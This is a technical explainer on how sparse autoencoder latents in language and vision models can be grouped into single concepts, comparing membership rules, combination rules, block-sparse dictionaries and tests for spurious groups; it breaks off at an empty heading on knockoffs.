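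Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes two latents on the temperature curve. The first, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end, and the second, about extreme heat, fires at the other. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the latents belong to a scale.

Latents divide years less neatly. Some carry information about the decade, while others respond to the last digit, so a group for "year" includes latents that fire on years a decade apart. A researcher who sees only the texts from 1987, 1997 and 2007 might label one of these latents "ends in 7" and never connect it with the rest of the group.

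### Finding groups from latents that exclude one another

The circle shows why decoder directions are an unreliable guide to such groups. With 24 latents, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so linking latents with similar directions would recover the whole circle. With four, neighbours are perpendicular and would not be linked. Latents on opposite sides always point in opposite directions, so a search for one latent's nearest neighbours would miss the far side even when many latents tile the circle. Decoder directions are no more reliable for compact capture, because its latents can be perpendicular to one another.

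Looking for latents that fire together fails on a shattered surface, where each latent covers a separate piece. Suppose seven latents each represent a day of the week, and 10% of tokens activate exactly one of them, with each day equally common. If two of these latents were independent, they would fire together on about 204 tokens in a million, but they never do. A method that rewards only positive co-activation gives the pair the lowest possible score, even though never firing together is good evidence that the latents are related.

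Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets, to make use of this evidence. They set sᵢ to +1 when latent i fires and −1 when it doesn't, then fit the probability of each overall pattern:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The first sum covers every pair of latents and the second every latent. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link between latents i and j after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they fire together more often than expected, negative if they exclude one another, and zero if neither gives further information about the other.

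The researchers next cluster latents by the absolute value of J, so that strong negative couplings join latents just as strong positive ones do. Finally, they check whether the activations within a cluster vary mainly along a few dimensions, as they should if the cluster covers one surface. The couplings are mostly positive in compact capture, mostly negative in shattering and mixed in dilution, so their signs indicate the regime.

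The final check is necessary because latents can exclude one another for other reasons. Latents for two subjects that rarely appear in the same text may have a negative coupling without representing values of a single concept. Exclusion is also hard to detect for rare concepts. If the seven latents for days of the week together fired on only one token in 10,000, two independent ones would fire together about once in five billion tokens, so never seeing them together would be weak evidence of exclusion. Exclusion would be detectable only if another latent marked the wider context, such as dates.

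The evidence for the method on Llama is encouraging but limited. To compare ways of measuring similarity, the researchers used labelled data to pick three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings clearly separated the nine latents by concept, while cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths did not. But a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated them about as well, so this comparison doesn't show that negative couplings helped.

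The full method, applied without labels to a BatchTopK SAE, found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that the researchers had not looked for, about measurement error and imprecision in science. These examples show that the method can find real surfaces, but they don't show how often a cluster is spurious. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe grouping features after training as a workaround. They place current SAEs in the dilution regime, where mixed couplings make the boundaries between clusters unclear.

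### When common surfaces use up the dictionary

Tiling makes groups larger, and it may also leave some concepts without any latents. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of allocation. If feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ latents, the SAE should choose the numbers nᵢ that minimise

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on that feature. An ordinary direction needs only one latent, after which more are useless. A surface can keep benefiting. Suppose that one more tile lowers the loss by 0.001 on a surface that occurs in 1% of tokens. The average saving is 0.00001 per token. A first latent for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens can save at most 0.000001 if missing that concept altogether costs 1. The tile is worth ten times as much to the training objective, even though it distinguishes nothing that a person would care about.

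Whether most additional latents go to surfaces that already have many depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each surface is proportional to n^−β, where n is the number of latents on that surface. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N. If β is smaller, that number grows only in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and most additional latents go to surfaces that already have many. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only about 3 million features because most of the remaining latents went to a single common surface.

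In that case, the groups for common continuous concepts would contain huge numbers of near-duplicate latents, while a rare concept might have none to group.

Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs behave this way. Their model assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, an assumption that absorption contradicts. They also found that tiling stopped early when the points varied in distance from the origin as well as in angle. A likely reason is that a ReLU latent can fire on less than half of the circle only if it has a threshold, and a fixed threshold makes it fire over a wider arc for strong activations than for weak ones. If real concepts vary in strength, as many presumably do, surfaces may use far fewer latents than the simulation suggests.

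### Blocks of directions as the unit

A researcher can train a dictionary whose basic units have several dimensions, which avoids reassembling a surface from its pieces. The network divides its coordinates into blocks and selects a few blocks for each input by the length of their activation vectors. Coordinates within a selected block can take any value, including negative ones, so the objective does not reward splitting a circle into arcs. The length of a block's vector measures how strongly the concept is present, and the vector's position within the block indicates which value the concept has.

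The subspace-aware SAE uses this design and minimises

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ‖DⱼEⱼ‖\*

Here Eⱼ and Dⱼ are the encoder and decoder of block j. The norm in the penalty is the sum of the singular values of their product, which discourages a block from using dimensions it doesn't need. The paper proves that every optimum represents a whole feature with one block if four conditions hold: the data consist of only that feature, spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace; only one block may fire; the block is large enough; and the penalty is small. The proof does not cover activations that combine several features, which is the case that matters in a language model.

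The main experiment trained this design on GPT-2 Small, with 4,096 blocks of six directions and 20 active blocks per token. The ordinary SAEs had the same total number of directions and an L0 of 120. The concept families included weekdays, months, colours and countries.

| | Subspace-aware SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
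| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of predicting activity from a description | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Share of the language model's performance kept | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The result for identifying family members is the most informative because it compares one block of six directions with up to six ordinary latents. The family absorption scores compare a whole block with individual latents, which gives the block an advantage. An ordinary SAE would presumably do better if a well-chosen group of its latents were scored together. The lower score for descriptions shows a drawback of larger units, since a block that covers several related things is harder to summarise in a sentence.

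Steering gives more direct evidence that blocks affect the model's output. In Mistral-7B, another open language model, removing the part of an activation that lay in the best month block cut the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the subspace of a block for a different concept left it at 84.7%. The researchers also selected the units that responded to month names, which were 77 latents in an ordinary SAE and eight blocks in their own. One block contained the complete ring of months in order, but a concept can still activate several blocks.

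In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) derive nearly the same design from a statistical argument. They assume that each surface contributes independently with a small probability, and that its point can lie anywhere within a ball in its subspace. The most probable code for an activation then minimises reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty for each active block. This justifies counting active blocks instead of coordinates, but the argument assumes the dictionary is known, so it does not guarantee that training will find the right blocks.

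They test three designs, which they call block-sparse featurizers. The plain version keeps the k blocks with the longest vectors. The "Grassmannian" version also makes the directions in each block perpendicular to one another and uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding. The "group lasso" version replaces the fixed number of blocks with a penalty on the sum of the vectors' lengths. On artificial sums of surfaces, individual blocks reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance of the surface they matched, compared with 53% for the units of a TopK SAE.

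The clearest example in a real network comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers had long known that some of its neurons each respond to curves at particular angles, and SAEs later found latents for angles those neurons missed. A single block from Fel and colleagues' dictionary responded to curves at every angle. The earlier detectors, which look like separate features when examined one at a time, were parts of one circular concept.

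The term "group-sparse" can be misleading because it also refers to a different design. In Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, a group is a pair of inputs, such as an image and its caption, and every latent still has one direction. If latent i has activation zᵢ on the image and wᵢ on the caption, the additional penalty is

Σ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

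The penalty is 2 when two separate latents are each active at strength 1 on one of the inputs, and √2 when one latent is active at that strength on both. It therefore favors latents shared by images and text. It reduced the number of latents that responded to only one kind of input, so a concept may no longer need separate latents for images and text. But it does not prevent a circle from being split across several latents.

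### Choosing the size of a block

If a block has fewer dimensions than the concept, the concept splits across blocks. On GPT-2 Small, reducing the subspace-aware SAE's blocks from six directions to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, almost as high as in an ordinary SAE. First-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%, as one might expect for a simpler concept.

A block that is too large can merge neighbouring concepts. One block with six directions in the GPT-2 dictionary responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. It could serve as a unit for "time", but detecting weekdays would require finding the right region within it. The penalty on singular values only partly corrects the size. In a test with known features, it reduced the effective dimension of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above the correct value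 of 1.

Fel and colleagues compare block sizes by counting the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy, because reconstruction error always improves with larger blocks. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 164 bits, while specifying which 64 of 32,768 latents are active takes about 664. If each block has four directions, both codes use 64 coordinates. Larger blocks need fewer bits to identify the active units but more coordinates for each one. On the vision model DINOv3, the total number of bits was lowest with two to four directions per block. When blocks could use up to 16 directions, the average block effectively used about three.

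These results do not give a size that suits every concept. The best size in vision may not apply to language, and many concepts may need only one even when the average is three. Any fixed size will be too large for some concepts or too small for others, as with a fixed dictionary size.

### When one direction is enough

The case for surfaces is strongest when the goal is to read a concept's value, such as which day of the week an input mentions. Detecting that the concept is present can be simpler. If the circle of days lies at a height h above the origin, its points are (cos θ, sin θ, h). The last coordinate is the same for every day, so one latent along that axis can detect all of them, and the plane of the circle is needed only to tell the days apart. If the circle is centred on the origin, about half of the days have a negative projection onto any direction in its plane, so no single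 latent can detect them all. A linear probe also fails, because an input that mentions no day sits at the circle's centre. Checking whether a linear probe can detect the concept at all therefore shows which case applies.

Some concepts appear to work as single directions. Kaushik and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this for a language model's refusal of requests and for certain facial characteristics in images. Five of the nine concepts that Bhalla and colleagues list, including formality and sentence length, vary along a single dimension. A straight direction can order the values of such a concept reasonably well unless the values lie on a curve that bends sharply.

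Researchers who favour surfaces concede much of this. Fel, Kowal and Byun call the assumption of straight lines "surprisingly powerful" in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Goodfire still considers SAEs useful as long as users know the method's limits. Fel and colleagues also suspect that block sparsity would suit language poorly if applied to it directly. The GPT-2 and Mistral results suggest that this is too pessimistic for concepts such as months, although blocks reconstructed activations slightly less well than ordinary latents.

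The number of concepts that need more than one direction is much less certain. The finding that a typical concept has two to four dimensions comes from vision models, which process images of three-dimensional scenes. When studying Llama, Bhalla and colleagues deliberately chose concepts that vary continuously, so their results are weak evidence of how common such concepts are among everything a language model represents.

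## What makes a set of latents one concept

Most available SAEs have no blocks, so a researcher who wants to treat several latents as one unit has to group them after training. This requires a membership rule, which picks a set S of latents from the dictionary, and a combination rule, which turns their activations on an input into a single result, such as "present" or a strength. Either rule can fail while the other works. In the worked example of absorption, the group contained the right two latents, but adding their activations gave 1.41 for a concept whose strength was 1. A group for doctors that includes a hospital latent will usually respond to hospitals, however carefully the researcher combines the activations.

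Four pairs of latents are useful for comparing rules about which latents belong to one concept. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" both belong to the concept "day of the week" but never fire on the same token. Latents for "doctor" and "hospital" often fire in the same text but represent two concepts. A general latent and a child that has absorbed it both belong in the group for the general concept, although one does not fire when the other does. In the fourth pair, two latents fire on "Dallas" in a question about state capitals, but one makes the answer "Austin" more likely and the other makes it less likely. Both are evidence that the text mentions Dallas, but if both were strengthened at once, their effects on the answer would largely cancel out.

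### Similar directions

The simplest membership rule links two latents when

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) ≥ t

and treats each connected set as a group. Leask and colleagues used it to choose which latents to swap between dictionaries, with t = 0.7 for GPT-2. It needs no text and no labels, only the decoder.

Latents with similar directions don't always fire on the same inputs. In one embedding model, Peng and colleagues compared a dictionary of 4,096 latents with larger dictionaries, using a matching threshold of 0.7. They found that 72.6% of the latents had a match in every larger dictionary when matched by direction, compared with 59.7% when matched by the correlation of their activations.

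Absorption poses the opposite problem, since latents that belong together can have quite different directions. Peng and colleagues broke down the directions of their prefix latents into those of a much larger dictionary. The latent for words starting with "a" was mostly the "a" direction, with a coefficient of 0.92. The latent that had absorbed the "ab" words combined an "ab" direction (0.85) with the "a" direction (0.36). If these components are perpendicular, the two latents have a cosine similarity of about 0.33, so a threshold of 0.7 would not link them. A threshold of 0.3 would, but in GPT-2 it would also link "make sure" with a latent for "suggest" and "report", whose similarity is 0.35.

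Directions are even less reliable when the latents come from different layers, because each layer's SAE learns to rebuild a different set of activations. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, replace the direction with the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly. Each token t gets a weight

wₜ = aₜ / Σ aₛ

where aₜ is the latent's activation on that token and the sum covers all the selected tokens. They represent each token by the model's activations in a space shared by both latents. The distance between two latents is then the lowest total cost of moving one set of weights onto the other, where moving weight between similar tokens is cheap. "Monday" and "Tuesday" could come out close although they never fire together. But two latents that fire on the same tokens in the same proportions have a distance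 of zero whatever they do to the output, so this measure would merge the "Dallas" pair.

### Firing together

A group can also consist of latents that fire on the same texts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used this rule to predict what a language model would learn from preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. Their SAE had about 65,000 latents, many of them too narrow to describe a behaviour. For each pair of latents g and h, they calculated the mutual information

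MI(g, h) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here a is 1 if g fires on a text and 0 if it doesn't, and b is defined the same way for h. The sum covers the four combinations of a and b, and p is the share of texts with each combination. The sum measures how much knowing whether one latent fires helps predict whether the other does. Dividing it by √(H_g H_h), where H is the entropy of each latent's firing, puts rare and common latents on the same scale, from 0 to 1.

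The researchers kept the highest-scoring 1% of pairs as links in a graph. They then ran Leiden community detection, an algorithm that looks for groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. After they dropped groups of fewer than four latents, 814 remained. One covers Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship.

They used the groups to predict how training on the preference data would change the model's responses, then trained the model to check the predictions. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group changed. This makes the groups a good summary of the dataset, but it doesn't show that each group is one concept. A group that mixed several topics would also pass this test if those topics rose and fell together.

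A small calculation shows why mixing is likely. Suppose that latents for "doctor", "hospital", "Monday" and "Tuesday" each fire on one short text in 1,000. If "doctor" and "hospital" fire together on half of their texts, their normalised mutual information is 0.37. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" never fire on the same text, theirs is only about 0.0001, because exclusion adds very little mutual information when both latents are this rare. In longer texts, the same rule could group the weekdays, since several of them often appear together in full documents such as timetables.

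In their work on surfaces, Bhalla and colleagues warn that raw co-activation doesn't distinguish parts of one concept from concepts that merely appear together. Their Ising couplings remove indirect links, but separate concepts, such as doctors and hospitals, may well be linked directly.

### Predicting a human label

With labelled data, a researcher can choose the latents that best predict the label. The k-sparse probe does this with learned weights. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, introduces a version that needs no weights and treats each latent as on or off. This version starts with all the images that have the label and chooses the latent whose firing best matches them. It then removes the images this latent covers, chooses the latent that best matches the rest, and repeats until the combined F1 stops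 rising or the group reaches a set size. An image counts as positive if any chosen latent fires.

To choose each latent, the researchers recommend a score that favours precision over recall:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β = 0.5

A single latent in the group can have low recall because others can detect the examples it misses, but adding more latents can't remove its false positives. On photographs of birds with detailed labels, groups of up to three latents still did much worse than a linear probe.

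The researchers motivate grouping with the label "striped belly", which may split into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. But their combination rule doesn't suit this example. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain stripes, and 100 of those have stripes on the belly. Suppose also that the belly latent fires on 500 images, including all 100 with striped bellies and 40 with stripes elsewhere.

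| Rule for "striped belly" | Images selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes latent alone | 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Either latent fires | 560 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Both latents fire | 140 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

For "striped belly", the procedure would stop after the stripes latent. Counting an image as positive when any latent in the group fires suits a concept that has split into kinds, but "striped belly" combines two properties. Requiring both the stripes latent and the belly latent to fire works better, but it still selects birds with a plain belly and striped wings, because neither latent encodes where the stripes are.

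The negative examples also affect which latents a label-based group includes, even when the latents themselves stay the same. Suppose a "doctor" latent fires on 80 of 100 texts about doctors and on nothing else, for an F1 of 0.89. A "hospital" latent fires on 15 of the other 20. If the data also contain 10 texts without doctors on which the hospital latent fires, adding it raises F1 to 0.93, so the procedure accepts it. If the data contain 40 such texts, adding it lowers F1 to 0.81, so the procedure leaves it out.

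Groups can be much larger than three. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trains probes for grammatical categories and keeps the latents with the most important weights. Some categories need far more latents than others. The combined set of 498 latents preserves most of the information needed to tell the categories apart. Of these latents, 12% are used for more than one category, an overlap that would be lost under a method like Leiden, which puts each latent in exactly one group.

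### Playing the same role in a computation

The rules so far don't depend on what the model does with a latent. Researchers who trace a model's computations start from an attribution graph, which shows the internal units that contributed to a particular output and how they affected one another. A graph can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge the ones that seem to have the same function into a different kind of group, called a supernode. Merging and labelling nodes by hand can take one to two hours per graph.

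Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate this. They applied it to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the method also accepts SAE latents. For a unit with activation m, they calculate two lists of numbers, which together form its attribution profile:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

contribution to output j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here xᵢ represents an input token and yⱼ is the model's score for a possible next token. The first list estimates which words made the unit active, and the second estimates which answers it made more or less likely. Let s_in and s_out be the cosine similarities of two units' lists on a prompt, with negative values set to zero. The overall similarity is their harmonic mean,

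2 s_in s_out / (s_in + s_out)

averaged over the prompts in which both units appear. It is zero if either similarity is zero. For the "Dallas" pair, s_in might be 0.9, but s_out is zero because the effects are opposite, so the similarity is zero. A plain average would give 0.45.

A clustering algorithm then divides the units into groups, with the number of groups set by the researcher. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", at most 0.1% of pairs of units within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% to 22.5% under standard clustering of the same profiles. However, the groups overlapped a good deal. With 64 groups, the silhouette score was only 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean clearer separation between groups.

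The groups affected the answer as expected. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting a group for the names of capital cities to zero made "Texas" the top answer.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. A language model describes each latent from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then sorts the descriptions into supernodes, assigns the leftovers and merges equivalent groups. The latents came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. On 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as going from Dallas to Texas, the method found a supernode for that step 97 times. In two of the other three cases, latents for the step were present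 but the method missed them.

The researchers also tested whether a description of the supernode was enough to pick out texts that activate its members. Accuracy was 81.7% for automatic groups, 81.8% for human-made groups of about the same size, and 54.7% for random groups. This shows that the labels fit the texts, but not that the members play the same role. The method doesn't use a latent's layer, its position in the prompt or the connections in the graph. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known steps of the calculation.

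### The rules on the same four pairs

The table shows whether each rule would put a pair in one group. For roles, it uses ADAG's similarity.

| | Monday, Tuesday | Doctor, hospital | General latent, absorbing child | Same trigger, opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired result | Together | Apart | Together | Together for detection, apart for steering |
| Similar directions | Depends on threshold | Apart at a high threshold | Usually apart | Either |
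| Firing together | Apart in short texts | Together | Apart | Together |
| Predicting a label | Together | Depends on negatives | Together if the child is common | Together |
| Same role | No direct link | Depends on prompts | No direct link | Apart |

Whether comparing directions groups the weekday latents together depends on how strongly each latent represents "day" in general. If the seven directions are evenly spaced on a circle centred on the origin, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, just below the usual threshold. If a shared "day" component raises the circle above the origin by a distance equal to its radius, the similarity is 0.81, which is above the threshold.

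ADAG has trouble with weekdays because it compares two units only on prompts in which both appear, and sets their similarity to zero if there are none. If every prompt mentions only one day, "Monday" and "Tuesday" can end up in the same group only through other units that resemble both. The same applies to a general latent that doesn't fire whenever its child does, even if both give the model the same information. Prompts that mention two days would allow a comparison, but the latents would have different effects if the prompt asked about the next day, and might have the same effect if it asked about working days.

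Latents with similar directions can still have opposite effects on an answer. To a first approximation, a latent's effect is its activation times dᵢ · g, where dᵢ is the latent's direction and g is the direction that makes the answer more likely. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart, so one can have a positive dot product with g and the other a negative one.

Labels come closest to the desired results because they define the concept, but they are the only option that requires someone to know the concept in advance. For finding unknown groups, a pair of latents that passes both the co-firing and direction tests is a better candidate than a pair that passes only one, because the two tests produce different errors. Requiring both would still leave out absorbing children.

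### Turning several activations into one result

Once a researcher has chosen the members, five common ways of combining them are:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Any member fires | 1 if some fᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Maximum | the largest fᵢ |
| Sum of contributions | ‖Σ fᵢdᵢ‖ |
| Projection | ‖Px‖, where P projects onto the span of the directions dᵢ |
| Learned weights | Σ wᵢfᵢ |

The sum of contributions adds vectors, so latents that point in similar directions reinforce one another. The projection measures how much of the model's activation x lies in the space that the group's directions span, and doesn't use the latents' activations.

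To see how the rules differ in the chemistry example, suppose the group contains latent A, for general chemistry, and latent C, which fires on drug synthesis but also on drug prices. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and a learned rule gives A a weight of 1 and C a weight of 0.5. Every rule except the first counts a score of at least 0.9 as chemistry.

| Text | Chemistry? | A | C | Any | Maximum | Sum | Projection | Learned |
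|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic reactions | Yes | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drug synthesis | Yes | 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Laboratory safety | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Polymers | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Drug prices | No | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Wine | No | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cooking | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

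No two rules select the same texts. Counting any activation as a match includes the text on wine, where A fires very weakly. Taking the maximum misses the text on laboratory safety because neither latent fires strongly enough alone. Only the projection detects the text on polymers, where a latent outside the group has absorbed the chemistry direction. A and C do not fire on that text, but the direction is still present in the model's activation. The projection also wrongly selects the text on cooking, where an unrelated feature overlaps with the group's span. Because the projection rule measures length, it gives the same result for an activation that points the opposite way.

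The learned rule makes the fewest errors only because the example assumes that someone chose its weights using labels. A rule learned from few labelled texts could just as easily reflect a chance difference between them.

Experiments support different rules for different purposes. For reading values such as days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues compared projections with partial reconstructions and with the raw activations of three latents per concept. The projections showed the circle or surface most faithfully. For matching labels, Klotz and colleagues ignored activation strength, which worked better in their tests than a similar procedure that used it.

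To compare groups of different sizes, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues took the share of latents in a group that fired on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response, and subtracted the same share for the rejected response. They used this instead of a plain sum because large groups and frequently active latents would dominate a sum. The score corrects for size but penalises groups whose latents fire on different inputs. A group of seven latents, one for each day of the week, would score at most 1/7 on a response that mentions one day, while a group of seven duplicates could score 1.

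*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* uses learned weights to identify which member of a family is present, such as which month. With six numbers as input, its blocks were about 17 percentage points more accurate than ordinary latents. With up to 24, the blocks reached 94.8% and ordinary latents 86.7%, so using a larger group removed about half of the gap. The membership rule probably explains some of the remaining gap, because it included only units that fired on at least half of the family's examples. This would usually exclude latents for a single month, which would best identify the month.

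Every rule that uses activations also assumes that members keep firing when a text becomes more specific. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that adding a compatible adjective to a noun can switch off many previously active latents. A rule that counts the concept as present when any member fires still works if one stays on, but a sum or an average would fall even though the concept is still there.

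### A feature, a summary or a surface

How to judge a group also depends on what one thinks the group represents. Some researchers hold that it represents a feature the model really has. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the ideal as a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. If a dictionary has more latents than there are concepts, and every latent represents a concept, some concepts must have more than one latent. A group is then a set of duplicate latents for one concept.

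Peng and colleagues give the most developed argument for true features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K fixed directions with non-negative strengths, and that these strengths can be recovered from the activation. They also assume that features occur in every combination of K, with strengths that vary freely. From this they prove that no other dictionary of the same size describes the activations exactly with K features per input, and that a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. Their prediction that larger dictionaries recover more of these features also assumes that SAEs come reasonably close to the lowest possible loss.

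On this view, groups are mostly a temporary fix for small dictionaries, whose latents are "molecules" that mix several true features. These latents should separate as the dictionary grows. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while a dictionary of 131,072 had a separate latent for each. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text also shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a standard alternative that doesn't use sparsity.

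The proof is only as good as its assumptions, and the first fails if concepts lie on curved surfaces. The assumption about combinations fails for a parent and child, which never occur in every combination because the child implies the parent. If p and c are their directions and z_p and z_c their strengths, then for any λ ≥ 0

z_p p + z_c c = (z_p + λz_c) p + z_c (c − λp)

Both sides use two latents that fire on exactly the same inputs, but the child's direction is different. Peng and colleagues accept this, and for hierarchies they prove only that an SAE recovers which inputs each feature fires on. So even if true features exist, similar directions are a poor way to decide which latents belong to a family.

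Arora and colleagues take a more pragmatic approach, arguing that nobody knows in advance what properties a good supernode should have, but that its intended use implies some. If people want to steer with a group, its members should not have opposite effects. If they want to read a graph, no single group should contain most of it. A group is good if it meets such requirements, whether or not it matches a single feature of the model. Patel and colleagues likewise let the prompt determine how fine the groups should be. For the question about Dallas, their instructions allow neighbouring southern states to form one group while Texas has its own.

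This can produce groups that explain a behaviour well without matching any familiar concept. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice, and found a group of 23 neurons that responded to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint. Few people looking for the cause would have thought to search for such a group, but doubling its activations raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 90%.

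A group chosen for one set of prompts may not work on others. A question about Atlanta, for example, would need Georgia kept separate and Texas merged with its neighbours. Changing the group to suit the prompt is acceptable when explaining a single answer, but a monitor must use the same group on inputs nobody has chosen. Even if a pragmatist counts working on new inputs as part of the purpose, whether a group does so depends on how the model represents the concept, so the purpose alone does not determine which group is right.

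Bhalla and colleagues defend a third view, that a concept is a geometric object and latents only sample it. They start from the curves and surfaces they found in Llama. An SAE can cover the same surface with many different sets of latents, all of which reconstruct it about equally well. Because these sets all share the surface, it is a better candidate for the concept than any one of them. This view would also explain why steering with one latent often works badly, since moving the activation in a straight line can take it off the surface.

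They present the model as an idealisation, and admit that calling these shapes "manifolds" is "partly hope". A more practical objection is that a multidimensional space can hold more than one concept. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) makes this point about dictionaries built from blocks. A block has room for a whole surface, but training does not ensure that one concept fills it, and some blocks in the paper responded to unrelated regions of images. A geometric unit therefore still needs a membership rule, now for directions or regions of a space, and that rule can fail in the same ways.

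The views about true features and surfaces lead to different predictions about larger dictionaries, assuming the limit on active latents also rises as needed. If weekdays are separate true features, the number of latents for "day of the week" should settle at about seven, or eight with a general one. If they lie on a circle that the SAE tiles with latents, the number could keep growing. Peng and colleagues found that larger dictionaries have about as many broad latents as smaller dictionaries but more narrow ones, which fits the first prediction. The large, overlapping groups that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama fit the second better. But the two teams studied different models and concepts. Peng and colleagues also followed the latents for words starting with "a" as the dictionary grew, but prefixes form a hierarchy rather than a circle, so the result doesn't settle the question for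 weekdays.

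## How to test a proposed group

A wrong group can easily have a sensible description and a good fit to the examples that suggested it, as proposed groups usually do. The tests below can expose different faults, and those that take less effort come first.

| Test | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|
| Precision and recall on labelled texts from new contexts | The group fits only the sample that produced it |
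| Comparison with the best single latent, matched random groups and a linear probe | Grouping adds nothing, any group of that size would do, or the group misses information the model has |
| Removal of each member | Some members are idle or harmful |
| Suppressing or raising the whole group | The group does not affect the model's output as its label suggests, or it affects much else besides |

A researcher with several SAEs of the same model can also check whether the group reappears when training starts from another seed.

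### What a good description leaves open

Researchers often ask a language model to describe a latent and then score the description. In *SAEBench*, the language model uses the description to predict which new texts activate the latent. The texts include some that activate it and random ones that do not.

This score barely drops when a latent fails to fire on texts that fit its description. For example, a latent that fires only on organic chemistry can be described as "chemistry" and still score almost perfectly, because few of the random texts are about other kinds of chemistry.

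A high score is also weak evidence that the model has learned the concept. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues (2025) that SAEs can get similar description scores on trained models and on models with random weights. This is probably because an untrained model's activations still carry information about which word it is reading. A latent can then fire reliably on "river", and a description that mentions the word will be accurate, even though the model has learned nothing about rivers. Descriptions of groups have the same weakness. One remedy is to run the same grouping and scoring procedure on an untrained copy of the model and compare the scores.

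### A perfect fit by chance

An SAE has so many latents that some set of them will fit almost any small sample. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents, and each fires on a random 10% of texts, whatever their topic. A researcher labels ten texts that contain a concept and ten that do not. About 19 latents will fire on at least five of the ten positive texts and on none of the negative ones. A search through combinations will almost certainly find three latents that together cover all ten positive texts and fire on none of the negative ones, which gives an F1 of 1.00.

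The same three latents fire on 27% of new texts, whether or not they contain the concept. If half of the new texts contain it, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.27 and F1 is 0.35.

More labels help, but larger groups need more of them. With 100 positive and 100 negative texts, fewer than one latent on average would stay silent on all the negatives, so the search above would fail. But if each latent fires on only 1% of texts, about 12,000 stay silent on the negatives, and a group of roughly 30 can cover all 100 positives. Latents in a real SAE are not independent, so the exact numbers will differ. Shuffling the labels and repeating the entire search measures the problem directly. If the search also finds a near-perfect group for the shuffled labels, the original fit is no evidence that the group represents the concept.

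### Limiting false selections with knockoffs

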